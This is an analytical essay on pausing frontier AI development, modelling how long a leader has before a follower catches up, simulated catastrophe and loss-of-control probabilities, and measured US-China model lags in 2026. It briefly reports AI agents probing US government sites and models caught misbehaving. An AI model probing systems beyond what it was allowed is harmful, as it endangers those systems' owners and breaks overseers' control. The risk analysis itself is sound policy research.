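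The evidence is only suggestive, because national productivity over 35 years is very different from a months-long race between AI developers. A lack of schooling is also unlikely to hold back a leading Chinese AI company, but a lack of chips could. A developer may know how the leader trained its best model and still lack the compute to train one like it.

### Measuring the gap

A model in which diffusion is proportional to the gap also needs a capability scale on which the size of a gap is meaningful. The formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader doesn't need such a scale, because it depends only on whether the follower has reached the leader's level. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes research productivity at each level to match, so the amount of research between two levels stays the same.

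The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that we can often use existing measures to tell which of two AI models is more capable, but not by how much. A gain of ten points on a test may be a small improvement at one end of the scale and a huge one at the other.

As an example, the essay compares two popular charts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen in roughly a straight line. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, has risen exponentially. The essay argues that the charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

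The choice affects how fast diffusion fades. Suppose diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap on a stretched scale, where the leader starts at four times the follower's level. Diffusion then falls off more steeply as the follower approaches. The follower from the earlier example, which starts six months behind and gets 80 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, now needs about 14.5 months to catch up. Together with the logistic version, this gives a range of roughly 10 to 14.5 months for the same lag and initial dependence on the leader.

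A single scale may also be too simple. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed results from the 39 benchmarks then in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and a single component accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second, much weaker component separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models do relatively well at *agentic* tasks, in which an AI works through many steps with little supervision, and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics.

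Both of Gan's formulas assume that two developers at the same level of capability get the same help from their models. But a follower that concentrates on making its models good at coding and running experiments could get most of the speed-up before it matches the leader overall, so it would catch up sooner than its general benchmark scores suggest. A follower that has trained its models mainly to score well on public tests would take longer to catch up than its scores suggest.

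### If the follower changes its effort

Gan fixes the follower's path in advance, so a halt by the leader doesn't make the follower try harder or ease off. But effort can change the catch-up time a lot. The follower in the earlier example is six months behind, with half the leader's compute and no diffusion. It needs 6.0 months to catch up if it carries on as before, 4.4 if it doubles the share of its compute that goes to research, and 8.0 if it halves that share.

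The same is true of a follower that copies. In the month-by-month example, a follower that doubled its own research as soon as the leader stopped would catch up in 8.2 months instead of 12.

There is some theoretical support for assuming that the follower makes a full effort. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a game in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is great enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader may pause while the follower races at full speed until it catches up, after which both may pause or slow down together.

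The follower has a reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to stop and wait for a slow rival. It also has little reason to hold back, because development has no direct cost in this game. But real developers have to pay for chips, electricity and staff, and a government or investor might decide that the expense is no longer urgent once the leader has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also leave out diffusion and accelerating research. Their firms share the same top speed, so a lead that took six months to build at that speed takes six months to close while the leader is paused.

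In older economic models of patent races, a firm's effort depends on its position in the race, and in some of them a firm that falls behind may become discouraged. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), draws on this tradition but keeps the share of compute that goes to research constant over time.

Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea of discouragement. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues varied competition by changing how much profit firms could make when they were level with each other. Stronger competition made level firms invest more in research, but it made lagging firms invest less, especially when they had little time left.

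AI developers may not behave like the participants in an economics experiment. If they did, a discouraged follower could become eager as the gap closed during a halt. Its own research would then speed up just as diffusion was running out, and it would cover the last part of the gap faster than Gan's model predicts.

A follower could also choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks China might respond to American restraint with similar rules, because it also wants AI development to be safe. The catch-up time would then be longer than any of these formulas give, but the leader would find out only after it had stopped.

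## Simulations of pausing, slowing and restarting

The catch-up formulas give how long a halted leader has before the follower catches up. They don't show how much safer the leader can become in that time or what happens after it restarts. Gan simulates both. In the baseline, a leader that stops for a year cuts the probability of a global AI catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. This reduction requires the leader to spend the year on safety research and the danger to end as soon as one country completes the takeoff period.

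### A scenario built from guesses

The simulation starts when the leader reaches Automated Coder. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to reach top-expert-dominating AI and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI) on the way. As before, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted at the start. The follower never slows down, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's at full speed.

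The 18 months and the 75 percent are scenario inputs that the AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example", and it said it was highly uncertain how hard AI would be to make safe. Other figures for the risk are much lower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a forecast of 25 percent for AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10 percent. If the leader's risk at full speed is 25 percent, the risk from a race between the two countries is 28 percent instead of 80 percent.

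The assumed productivity of safety research is also based on a guess. The AI Futures Project supposed that a government cap on each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors, might reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of the danger at every later level of capability to achieve it. Because Gan's calibration assumes that a year's pause helps, the simulations can't be used to test whether it does. They are more useful for comparing different ways to use the year.

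At full speed, three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. The risk of catastrophe starts at about 0.5 percent a month and rises until a month at the final level would carry a risk of about 70 percent.

### A year of safety work or a year of sales

The leader normally spends half its compute on making its models more capable, 5 percent on safety and the rest on serving customers. Gan compares a pause that moves that half to safety with one that uses all the compute to serve customers. The table splits the probability of a catastrophe by the country whose AI causes it.

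| Leader's choice | Probability of catastrophe | Caused by leader's AI | Caused by follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Pause 12 months, research compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Pause 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |

A pause of the same length reduces the risk by 51 percentage points if the leader moves its research compute to safety, but by 9 points if it uses all its compute to serve customers. In the first case, safety knowledge grows about 2.2 times as fast as usual. In the second, it still grows at half the usual rate because the company learns something from watching its models in use. The follower also overtakes the leader in the second case.

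The leader in the 29 percent run uses up its whole catch-up time, so the follower is level with it when the leader restarts. That leaves no reserve in case the follower was closer than the leader thought. If a leader kept three months in reserve, it would have only nine for the pause.

A longer catch-up time allows a longer pause. If the leader's country halves the rate of diffusion, the same 12-month pause leaves a risk of 25 percent. The leader can also extend the pause to 15.2 months, which reduces the risk to 18 percent. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter allows a pause of 13.5 months and leaves a risk of 24 percent.

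### If the danger doesn't end with the winner

All these results assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first reaches top-expert-dominating AI, which it might, for example, use to stop the other from doing anything catastrophic. Gan calls this a substantive assumption and also tests the alternative, in which each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff period. Under that alternative, the 29 percent becomes 94 percent.

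The follower has hardly begun the dangerous part of takeoff when the leader finishes. After a 12-month pause, the leader restarts with four times its original compute, so it completes the whole takeoff period in about 11 months and finishes in month 23. By Gan's equations, the follower is then about 0.3 of the way along the capability index, and most of the danger is in the second half. If nobody stops the follower, it goes through that half with much less safety knowledge than the leader had.

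The follower's own safety work therefore matters much more in this version. If its safety knowledge grows as fast as the leader's ordinarily does, the figure falls from 94 percent to 62 percent. If it keeps its slower rate but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the figure is 47 percent. A race at full speed gives 94 percent in both cases, so the pause still helps a lot if the follower is reasonably careful or can use what the leader learned.

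A leader that doubts it could neutralise its rival's AI has a strong reason to publish its safety research during a pause, because it can't rely on the pause alone, however long its lead is.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader may prefer to slow down. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap moves toward a resting level that depends on the follower's own research speed, a, and the diffusion rate, δ:

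G* = (ν − a) / δ

Gan's *overtaking threshold* is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower never catches a leader that moves at least this fast, but it eventually overtakes a slower one unless that leader finishes first. The threshold is low for a follower that mostly copies, because copying alone can't take it past the leader.

Staying ahead doesn't preserve the catch-up time, though. The next table applies Gan's equations to the earlier month-by-month example, in which the gap was 6 units, the leader had been moving at 1 unit a month, and the follower's own research added 0.2 units a month.

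| Leader's speed, units a month | Gap after a year | Catch-up time after a year | Is the leader overtaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 months | No |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 months | No |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.4 months | No |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 months | After 16.5 months |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 months | After 12.1 months |

A leader moving at 0.2 units a month is never overtaken, but after a year it has lost almost two thirds of its catch-up time, and the rest keeps shrinking. If it then found a serious fault in its models and had to stop completely, it would have 4.4 months to fix it instead of 12.

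In the full model, where research accelerates, the leader can cut research from 50 percent of its compute to about 0.86 percent and stay ahead indefinitely. This figure is so low because the calibrated follower's own research runs at only 0.13 times the leader's speed. By the same rule, if the follower's research ran at 0.42 times the leader's speed, the leader would have to devote about 9 percent of its compute to research.

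Slowing more doesn't always reduce the risk either. The table shows the leader's lowest catch-up time and the probability of a catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country finishes.

| Leader's policy | Lowest catch-up time | Probability of catastrophe | Caused by leader's AI | Caused by follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 11% | 31% |
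| 0.85% on research, 25% on safety | 0.0 months | 67% | 4% | 64% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 1.5 months | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 3.9 months | 87% | 51% | 36% |

The 5 percent policy uses a split of compute that the AI Futures Project gave as an example. Cutting research further, to 0.85 percent, makes the leader's own AI safer but lengthens its takeoff period to 47 months. Meanwhile, the follower is developing AI with less safety knowledge, and total risk rises from 41 to 67 percent.

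The last two policies make things worse than an open race. Without a follower, they would lower the leader's risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent. But both slow the leader mainly at the end of the takeoff period, so a follower with weaker safety practices can catch up when AI is most dangerous. This counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late. The group concedes that if security is poor, it might be better to spend the time at lower capability levels, where rivals would have less to steal or distil.

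### When both countries pause

If both countries stop improving their models, the capability gap stays the same, but the catch-up time still falls because each country's stock of chips keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumes work in the second year of the pause has the same gap to close as one that resumed on the first day, but it has several times as much compute.

Gan calculates how fast the catch-up time falls for three followers, all six months behind at the start.

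| Time since both countries paused | Calibrated follower, which mostly copies | No copying, half the leader's compute | No copying, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |

Catch-up time shrinks most slowly against the follower that copies, because more chips speed up that follower's own research but not its diffusion. After two years it is still less than half what it was at the start, even though the gap between the two countries' best models hasn't changed. If inspectors need ten months to notice that the follower has resumed, they would notice before it caught up if it resumed on the first day of the pause, but not if it resumed after a year.

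A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. If both countries pause for 12 months and spend the time on safety, the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. A joint pause of 24 months reduces it to 7 percent, and one of 36 months to 2.3 percent. The leader couldn't pause alone for that long without being overtaken. The improvement depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Without that assumption, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

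Growing compute causes the decline in catch-up time, so an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would prevent that decline. Gan doesn't simulate such an agreement, which would require a government to persuade its industry to stop both buying chips and training models.

### Overtaken, but first to finish

The leader can pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. Gan also describes a run in which the leader waits for 36 months while the follower secretly continues from the start. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after 12 months, but the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, in month 39.6.

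Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research. The leader's compute doubles every six months while it waits. By Gan's equations, the leader restarts with 64 times its original compute, retakes the lead in just under two months, and finishes less than two months after that.

This depends on how weak the follower is. The next table applies the same equations to the stronger followers from the earlier comparison of diffusion shares. All of them start six months behind and keep going while the leader waits.

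| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time | Month in which the follower would finish | Longest wait after which the leader still finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 12.0 months | 48 | 46 months |
| 0.27 | 9.1 months | 37 | 33 months |
| 0.42 | 7.6 months | 31 | 24 months |
| 0.71 | 6.0 months | 24 | 13 months |

A follower with twice the calibrated research speed would beat a leader that waited 36 months. But in every row, the leader can wait at least twice as long as the catch-up time and still win, so the catch-up time greatly understates how long a leader can stop if finishing first is all that matters.

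Few governments would plan on this basis. A follower that is ahead for two years might use its better models for espionage, cyberattacks or weapons before either side finishes, which is why Gan notes that a temporary lead could be valuable. In the longest waits, the follower also goes through most of the dangerous part of takeoff before the leader restarts, so the leader might finish first only because the follower had not yet caused a catastrophe.

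The simulation also makes some assumptions that favour the follower and others that favour the leader. The leader can't learn from the follower while it is behind, which makes its return slower than it might be. But the leader's compute keeps growing at the old rate through three years without a new model, and investors might not pay for that.

### How much safety a year buys

Gan relates time to safety by asking how long a leader would need to make its final model acceptably safe. This version models the rival only as a limit on delay, so the leader can reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. A leader that would take 18 months at full speed therefore has 30 months in total.

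The target is to limit monthly risk to about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, or 4.8 percent for all three together. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of merely using the final model would be about 57 times this limit. Halving the danger once would reduce it to about 28 times the limit, and halving it again would reduce it to about 14 times. It takes about 5.8 halvings to reach the limit.

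How long a halving takes depends on how the leader uses its compute. These figures follow from Gan's calibration:

| Use of compute during the pause | Months per halving | Halvings in 12 months | Danger left at each later level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on safety | 2.9 | 4.1 | 6% |
| Research compute moved to safety | 3.7 | 3.2 | 11% |
| The usual 5% on safety | 8.0 | 1.5 | 36% |
| All on customers | 16.1 | 0.7 | 60% |

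If all compute goes to safety, 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months, and a year is enough for about four. Putting twenty times the usual compute into safety makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns and because half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute.

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which by the same conversion is enough time for 1.5 halvings. A catch-up time of 7.6 months is enough for 2.6 halvings. These are upper limits, since the leader would have to use all of the catch-up time and turn away every customer to reach them.

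The remaining halvings have to come after the restart. If the leader spends a year entirely on safety, then returns to its original pace for the takeoff period and devotes 5 percent of compute to safety, it gains 2.2 more halvings, for a total of 6.3. This is slightly less than the roughly 6.8 it needs, because training the final model is also dangerous, and doing so at full pace doubles the monthly risk. If using the final model were the only danger, 6.3 halvings would be enough.

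The leader can do better because compute has quadrupled during the pause. To repeat its original path a year late, it needs one eighth of its compute for research instead of half. If it puts the rest into safety, it gains another 5.8 halvings during the takeoff period and easily meets the target. The probability that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe falls to 2 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months. This calculation ignores the chance that the follower's AI causes a catastrophe.

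These results depend on the assumed productivity of safety research. If research is half as productive, each halving takes 5.9 months and the 5.8 halvings needed take 34 months, more than the 30 available. Gan calculates that no plan can both stay within the risk limit and meet the deadline if productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed value. The plan that puts all spare compute into safety needs productivity to be at least 69 percent of that value.

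### When should the leader pause?

In Gan's baseline, where the takeoff period lasts 18 months, a leader that pauses alone does best to pause immediately, at Automated Coder. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months, the best time to pause is month 14.8. That pause can last 11.9 months and leaves a 49 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 87 percent in a race.

The argument for pausing immediately is that safety knowledge makes every later model safer, so learning it earlier reduces more danger. Early models are also fairly safe to keep using during the research. A leader that pauses late in the takeoff period keeps using a model that is already dangerous, and little of the danger is still ahead, so the research can prevent less. Gan calculates that pausing to move research compute into safety raises total risk if the pause begins after month 16.7.

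Gan's simulated leader keeps using its latest model during a pause. In practice, a company that paused because that model was dangerous could stop using it, as the AI Futures Project recommends for a model caught misbehaving. The simulations may therefore make late pauses look worse than they are.

Gan's baseline assumes that better models don't make safety research more productive. One objection is that they should, in which case a leader should wait to pause until it has them. To test this, Gan lets the productivity of safety research triple over the takeoff period and, in a separate test, lets half of early safety knowledge become useless for the strongest models. These tests have no follower, and the leader restarts at the pace it would have had without the pause.

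| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best start, 18-month takeoff | Best start, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | Month 21.3 |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | Month 26.1 |

Tripled productivity alone doesn't change the best time to pause. An immediate 12-month pause already removes about 89 percent of the danger at every later level, so a later, more productive pause can remove little more, and the leader has already faced some of the danger before it starts. The best time moves well into an 18-month takeoff only if early knowledge also goes out of date. Pausing in month 9.2 then reduces the risk by 47.9 percentage points, about three more than the 44.8 from pausing at once.

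So the objection is only partly right. Whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones matters more than whether safety research gets faster. If safety research on early models were mostly irrelevant to later ones, the case for an early pause would fail, and Gan has no data on how relevant it is.

The result of month 14.8 for the slower takeoff comes from how the leader restarts. Changes in productivity and lost knowledge can't explain it, because it assumes neither. In the tests in the table, the leader returns to its original pace and gives its extra compute to customers. In the simulations with a follower, it puts the usual half of its much larger compute into research and rushes to make up the lost time.

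In Gan's equations, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff delays the finish by 5.2 months. At the start of a 36-month takeoff, it delays the finish by only 2.0 months, because the leader has longer to make up the time. Waiting until month 14.8 to pause delays the finish by four to five months. The later pause probably does better because this delay gives the leader more time to build safety knowledge before it finishes. If the leader committed to restarting slowly, it would have less reason to wait.

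### Does a pause store up a faster takeoff?

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* is older and much simpler, and its main worry is also a rapid restart. It assumes that AI capability depends on spending, better chips and better software, and that an explosive takeoff begins once capability reaches a fixed level. If software progress has been slow, developers reach that level by spending more and using better chips. Many software improvements then remain to be made, and the AI systems can make them very quickly because there is enough hardware to run many of these systems.

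In the model's main illustration, spending grows three times as fast before takeoff, and the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. The author expects a pause in software research to have a similar effect but doesn't simulate one. The author calls the parameters partly arbitrary and warns that the numbers aren't predictions, so only the direction of the effect is of interest.

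In Gan's simulation, the leader also restarts with more compute and moves faster than before, but the speed lowers the risk because the leader spends less time at each dangerous level. Gan tests a 12-month pause in which safety research produces nothing. Such a pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but one that begins after month 12.8 raises it.

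The two models differ on whether speed itself is dangerous. In Gan's model, the danger of training stronger AI depends on how much more capable it becomes, regardless of speed. The older model's author worries that a very fast takeoff gives people too little time to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. Gan accepts that a rapid restart could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. A leader could avoid this by limiting its pace after the pause, but that would be hard if a follower had just caught up.

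In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the danger of advanced AI against the deaths from disease and ageing that it might prevent, considering only people alive today. For many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This is closer to a late pause than to Gan's immediate one, but the two results are not directly comparable because Gan's probabilities don't count the lives lost by waiting.

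Bostrom finds that the best delay is short when safety research progresses either very quickly or very slowly, and long when the rate is in between. Fast progress soon reduces the danger, while slow progress means that waiting achieves little. Gan finds a similar effect of fast progress in joint pauses: the second year reduces the probability of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points, the third by about 5, and the fourth by less than 1.

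## Measured lags and actual pauses

Gan's simulations begin with a follower six months behind. Most measurements of Chinese AI in 2026 show a lag close to that, but some people have claimed that the gap is much smaller or much larger. Stanford researchers wrote in their 2026 AI Index that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported in April. In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot", according to Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

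Every published figure describes either the calendar lead or the capability gap. Nobody has measured a catch-up time, because no leading developer has stopped for long enough. OpenAI came closest in 2026, when it stopped part of its work for two weeks in the summer and for eleven days in the autumn.

### Chinese and open models

Epoch AI calculates China's lag for each day. It takes the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score of any Chinese model released by then and counts how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower. Scores within a point of each other count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

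The same method gives similar results for the summer of 2026, using the scores Epoch AI had collected by September 1. On July 15, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. American models had passed its level on December 11, 2025, so China was 7.1 months behind. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 5.3 months by mid-August.

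The measured lag jumps whenever a strong model comes out, so one reading can easily be a month or two away from the average. A sudden drop of almost three months doesn't mean that China's researchers made that much progress overnight. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for a recent model typically extends two or three points on each side, and two and a half points is about two months of progress at the recent pace.

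Stanford's AI Index shows a much smaller gap because it relied on Arena scores, for which people compare two models' answers and choose the better one (Rogelberg, 2026). Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. That percentage can't be converted directly into months, and users may not notice differences that matter on hard technical work. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model in mid-March was ten points, or just over seven months, behind the best American one. In written testimony to a US House committee in April, Kyle Chan put the lag at "several months or more", which is closer to Epoch AI's figure.

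The lag can also be measured between *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so this comparison overlaps heavily with the one between the two countries. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, open models were on average four months, or eight points on the index, behind closed ones. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

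The four-month figure uses a lenient test. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the scores. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model must have a strictly higher score, the lag grows to six months.

Tests of particular skills also give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly in September. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

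Together, these measurements support a lag of roughly four to seven months, close to the range the AI Futures Project uses. Epoch AI warns that its general figure for open models may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers put more effort into raising public scores.

### American companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have been close together, and other American companies have been some way behind. The next table shows individual developers' lags, calculated with the method Epoch AI uses to measure China's lag and based on each developer's best public model on August 13, 2026.

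| Developer | Best public model | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Leader |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Level |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.3 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.3 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.3 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.2 months |
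| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.2 months |

The difference between 5.3 and 6.2 months is not meaningful, because DeepSeek would have had the shorter lag if its model had scored 0.04 points higher.

Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the leader than the Chinese companies were, which matters more for a pause. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to stop together that month, they would have had to watch several followers, some of them American, that were all about equally far behind. A government that halted all American developers would have eliminated the domestic competition but gained almost no extra time before the remaining followers caught up.

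The order at the top also depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but found it weak at software engineering.

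The software score may better predict which company will progress fastest, so the company with the lower overall score could have been in the better position.

### What is a five-point lead worth?

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, and the previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates, so one can convert the five points into months:

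5 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 months a year ≈ 4.3 months

By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks both models at the top of its index. A four-month gap may therefore leave less time for a substantial safety project than it seems to.

The conversion was arithmetically correct. It expresses the capability gap as the time the industry's record takes to rise by five points at its average pace. The calculation uses no information about OpenAI's own situation, so the result would be 4.3 months whether OpenAI had a better model ready for release or had just lost all its chips.

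By Epoch AI's day-by-day method, the lag was zero on the day Fable 5.2 came out, because OpenAI had matched the record until the day before. The lag could then grow by only one day per day until OpenAI's next release. The lead from Fable 5.2 is therefore zero, a week or four months, depending on the measure.

The conversion from points to months also depends on the assumed pace of progress. Epoch AI's trend predicted a record of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90 percent interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range. The trend line didn't reach 174 until April 2027. If gaining five points now takes half as long, the gap is only about two months.

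Revisions to the index can matter almost as much. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis and 169 in November. At the usual rate, three points equal about two and a half months, more than half of Anthropic's lead when converted to months.

### Models nobody outside can test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic's release, so its development must already have been well advanced by then. OpenAI was therefore closer to Anthropic than the public scores on November 9 suggested. The tie doesn't establish a catch-up time of eight days, because Anthropic may also have had something better in development.

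Both companies had used stronger models than the ones they sold. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that an unreleased, more powerful model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, describes an outside research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum conjecture from 2008. That report appeared two days before Fable 5.2 came out.

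Safety decisions also affect release dates. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A company that delays a release for safety reasons looks further behind on public measures even if its research has not slowed.

The size of the error depends on how long each side keeps its models private:

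actual lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public lead is five months, the leader keeps a model for three months before releasing it, and the follower waits only one. The leader is then seven months ahead. If the delays are reversed, it is three months ahead. Public scores would be the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a leader deciding whether it can stop for four months, because that pause is shorter than the first lead and longer than the second.

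Even perfect knowledge of internal models wouldn't be enough to determine the catch-up time, which also depends on the follower's chips and how much it copies from the leader.

### How much is AI speeding up research?

The argument about leads assumes that AI now accelerates AI research. OpenAI published the most direct figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on November 18, 2026. The company estimates that its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23 percent in March.

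For a simple estimate of how much this could speed up research, suppose all research consisted of tasks like these and researchers spent no time on the tasks an agent finished. In October, people would have had to do only 54 percent of the work, so research would have gone 1.85 times as fast as without AI. In March, it would have gone 1.3 times as fast.

The true effect could be smaller, because researchers have to check the agents' work, many projects take much longer than four hours, and experiments still have to wait for chips. It could also be larger, because agents can run hundreds of experiments that nobody would have had time for. OpenAI's figures show that AI does a growing share of the work, but they don't show how much faster models improve as a result.

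March to October is seven months, about the average lag of Chinese models in Epoch AI's earlier data. If a follower's agents are now as useful as OpenAI's were in March, the follower has a speed-up of 1.3 in this calculation and the leader has 1.85. On the same-assistance intuition, the follower would reach 1.85 in another seven months.

But that help is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A follower with equally good models but fewer chips might not be able to give its researchers that much AI.

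The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. On November 22, OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on the company's own code. METR then calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, would suggest a slowdown.

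The timing fits AI-accelerated research, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. A large increase in compute, better data or one important discovery could also make the loss fall faster. Progress has sped up before, at a time when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI found that the record on its index rose by 6 points per year before the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points per year after they arrived in September 2024.

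A faster fall in loss also needn't mean an equally large gain in capability. The index record rose in a straight line from September 2024 to at least June 2026, with no visible bend when the loss began to fall faster. Fable 5.2 might be the start of a bend, but one model at the edge of the expected range is weak evidence. The models with the lowest loss may also not have been released yet.

High scores may not mean AI can replace researchers. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. An assistant can still be very useful without meeting that standard, so the result is stronger evidence against full automation than against a moderate speed-up.

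OpenAI's success rates were also uneven, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. The harder task could delay any project that needs both, as human review did at Anthropic.

So the premise is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The task figures are consistent with a speed-up of less than two, and METR's factor of seven should not be treated as the speed-up of research as a whole. With a speed-up that small, calendar leads and catch-up times for equally equipped rivals would still be fairly similar to those in ordinary technological competition, and the enormous gaps in Gan's late takeoff period would be some way off.

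### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. It first cut off its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

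For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped *reinforcement learning* on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, as were many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities.

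The pause delayed some of OpenAI's most important training but did not halt the company's progress. OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. A follower using OpenAI's products could still learn from them, and OpenAI's researchers could still look for better methods.

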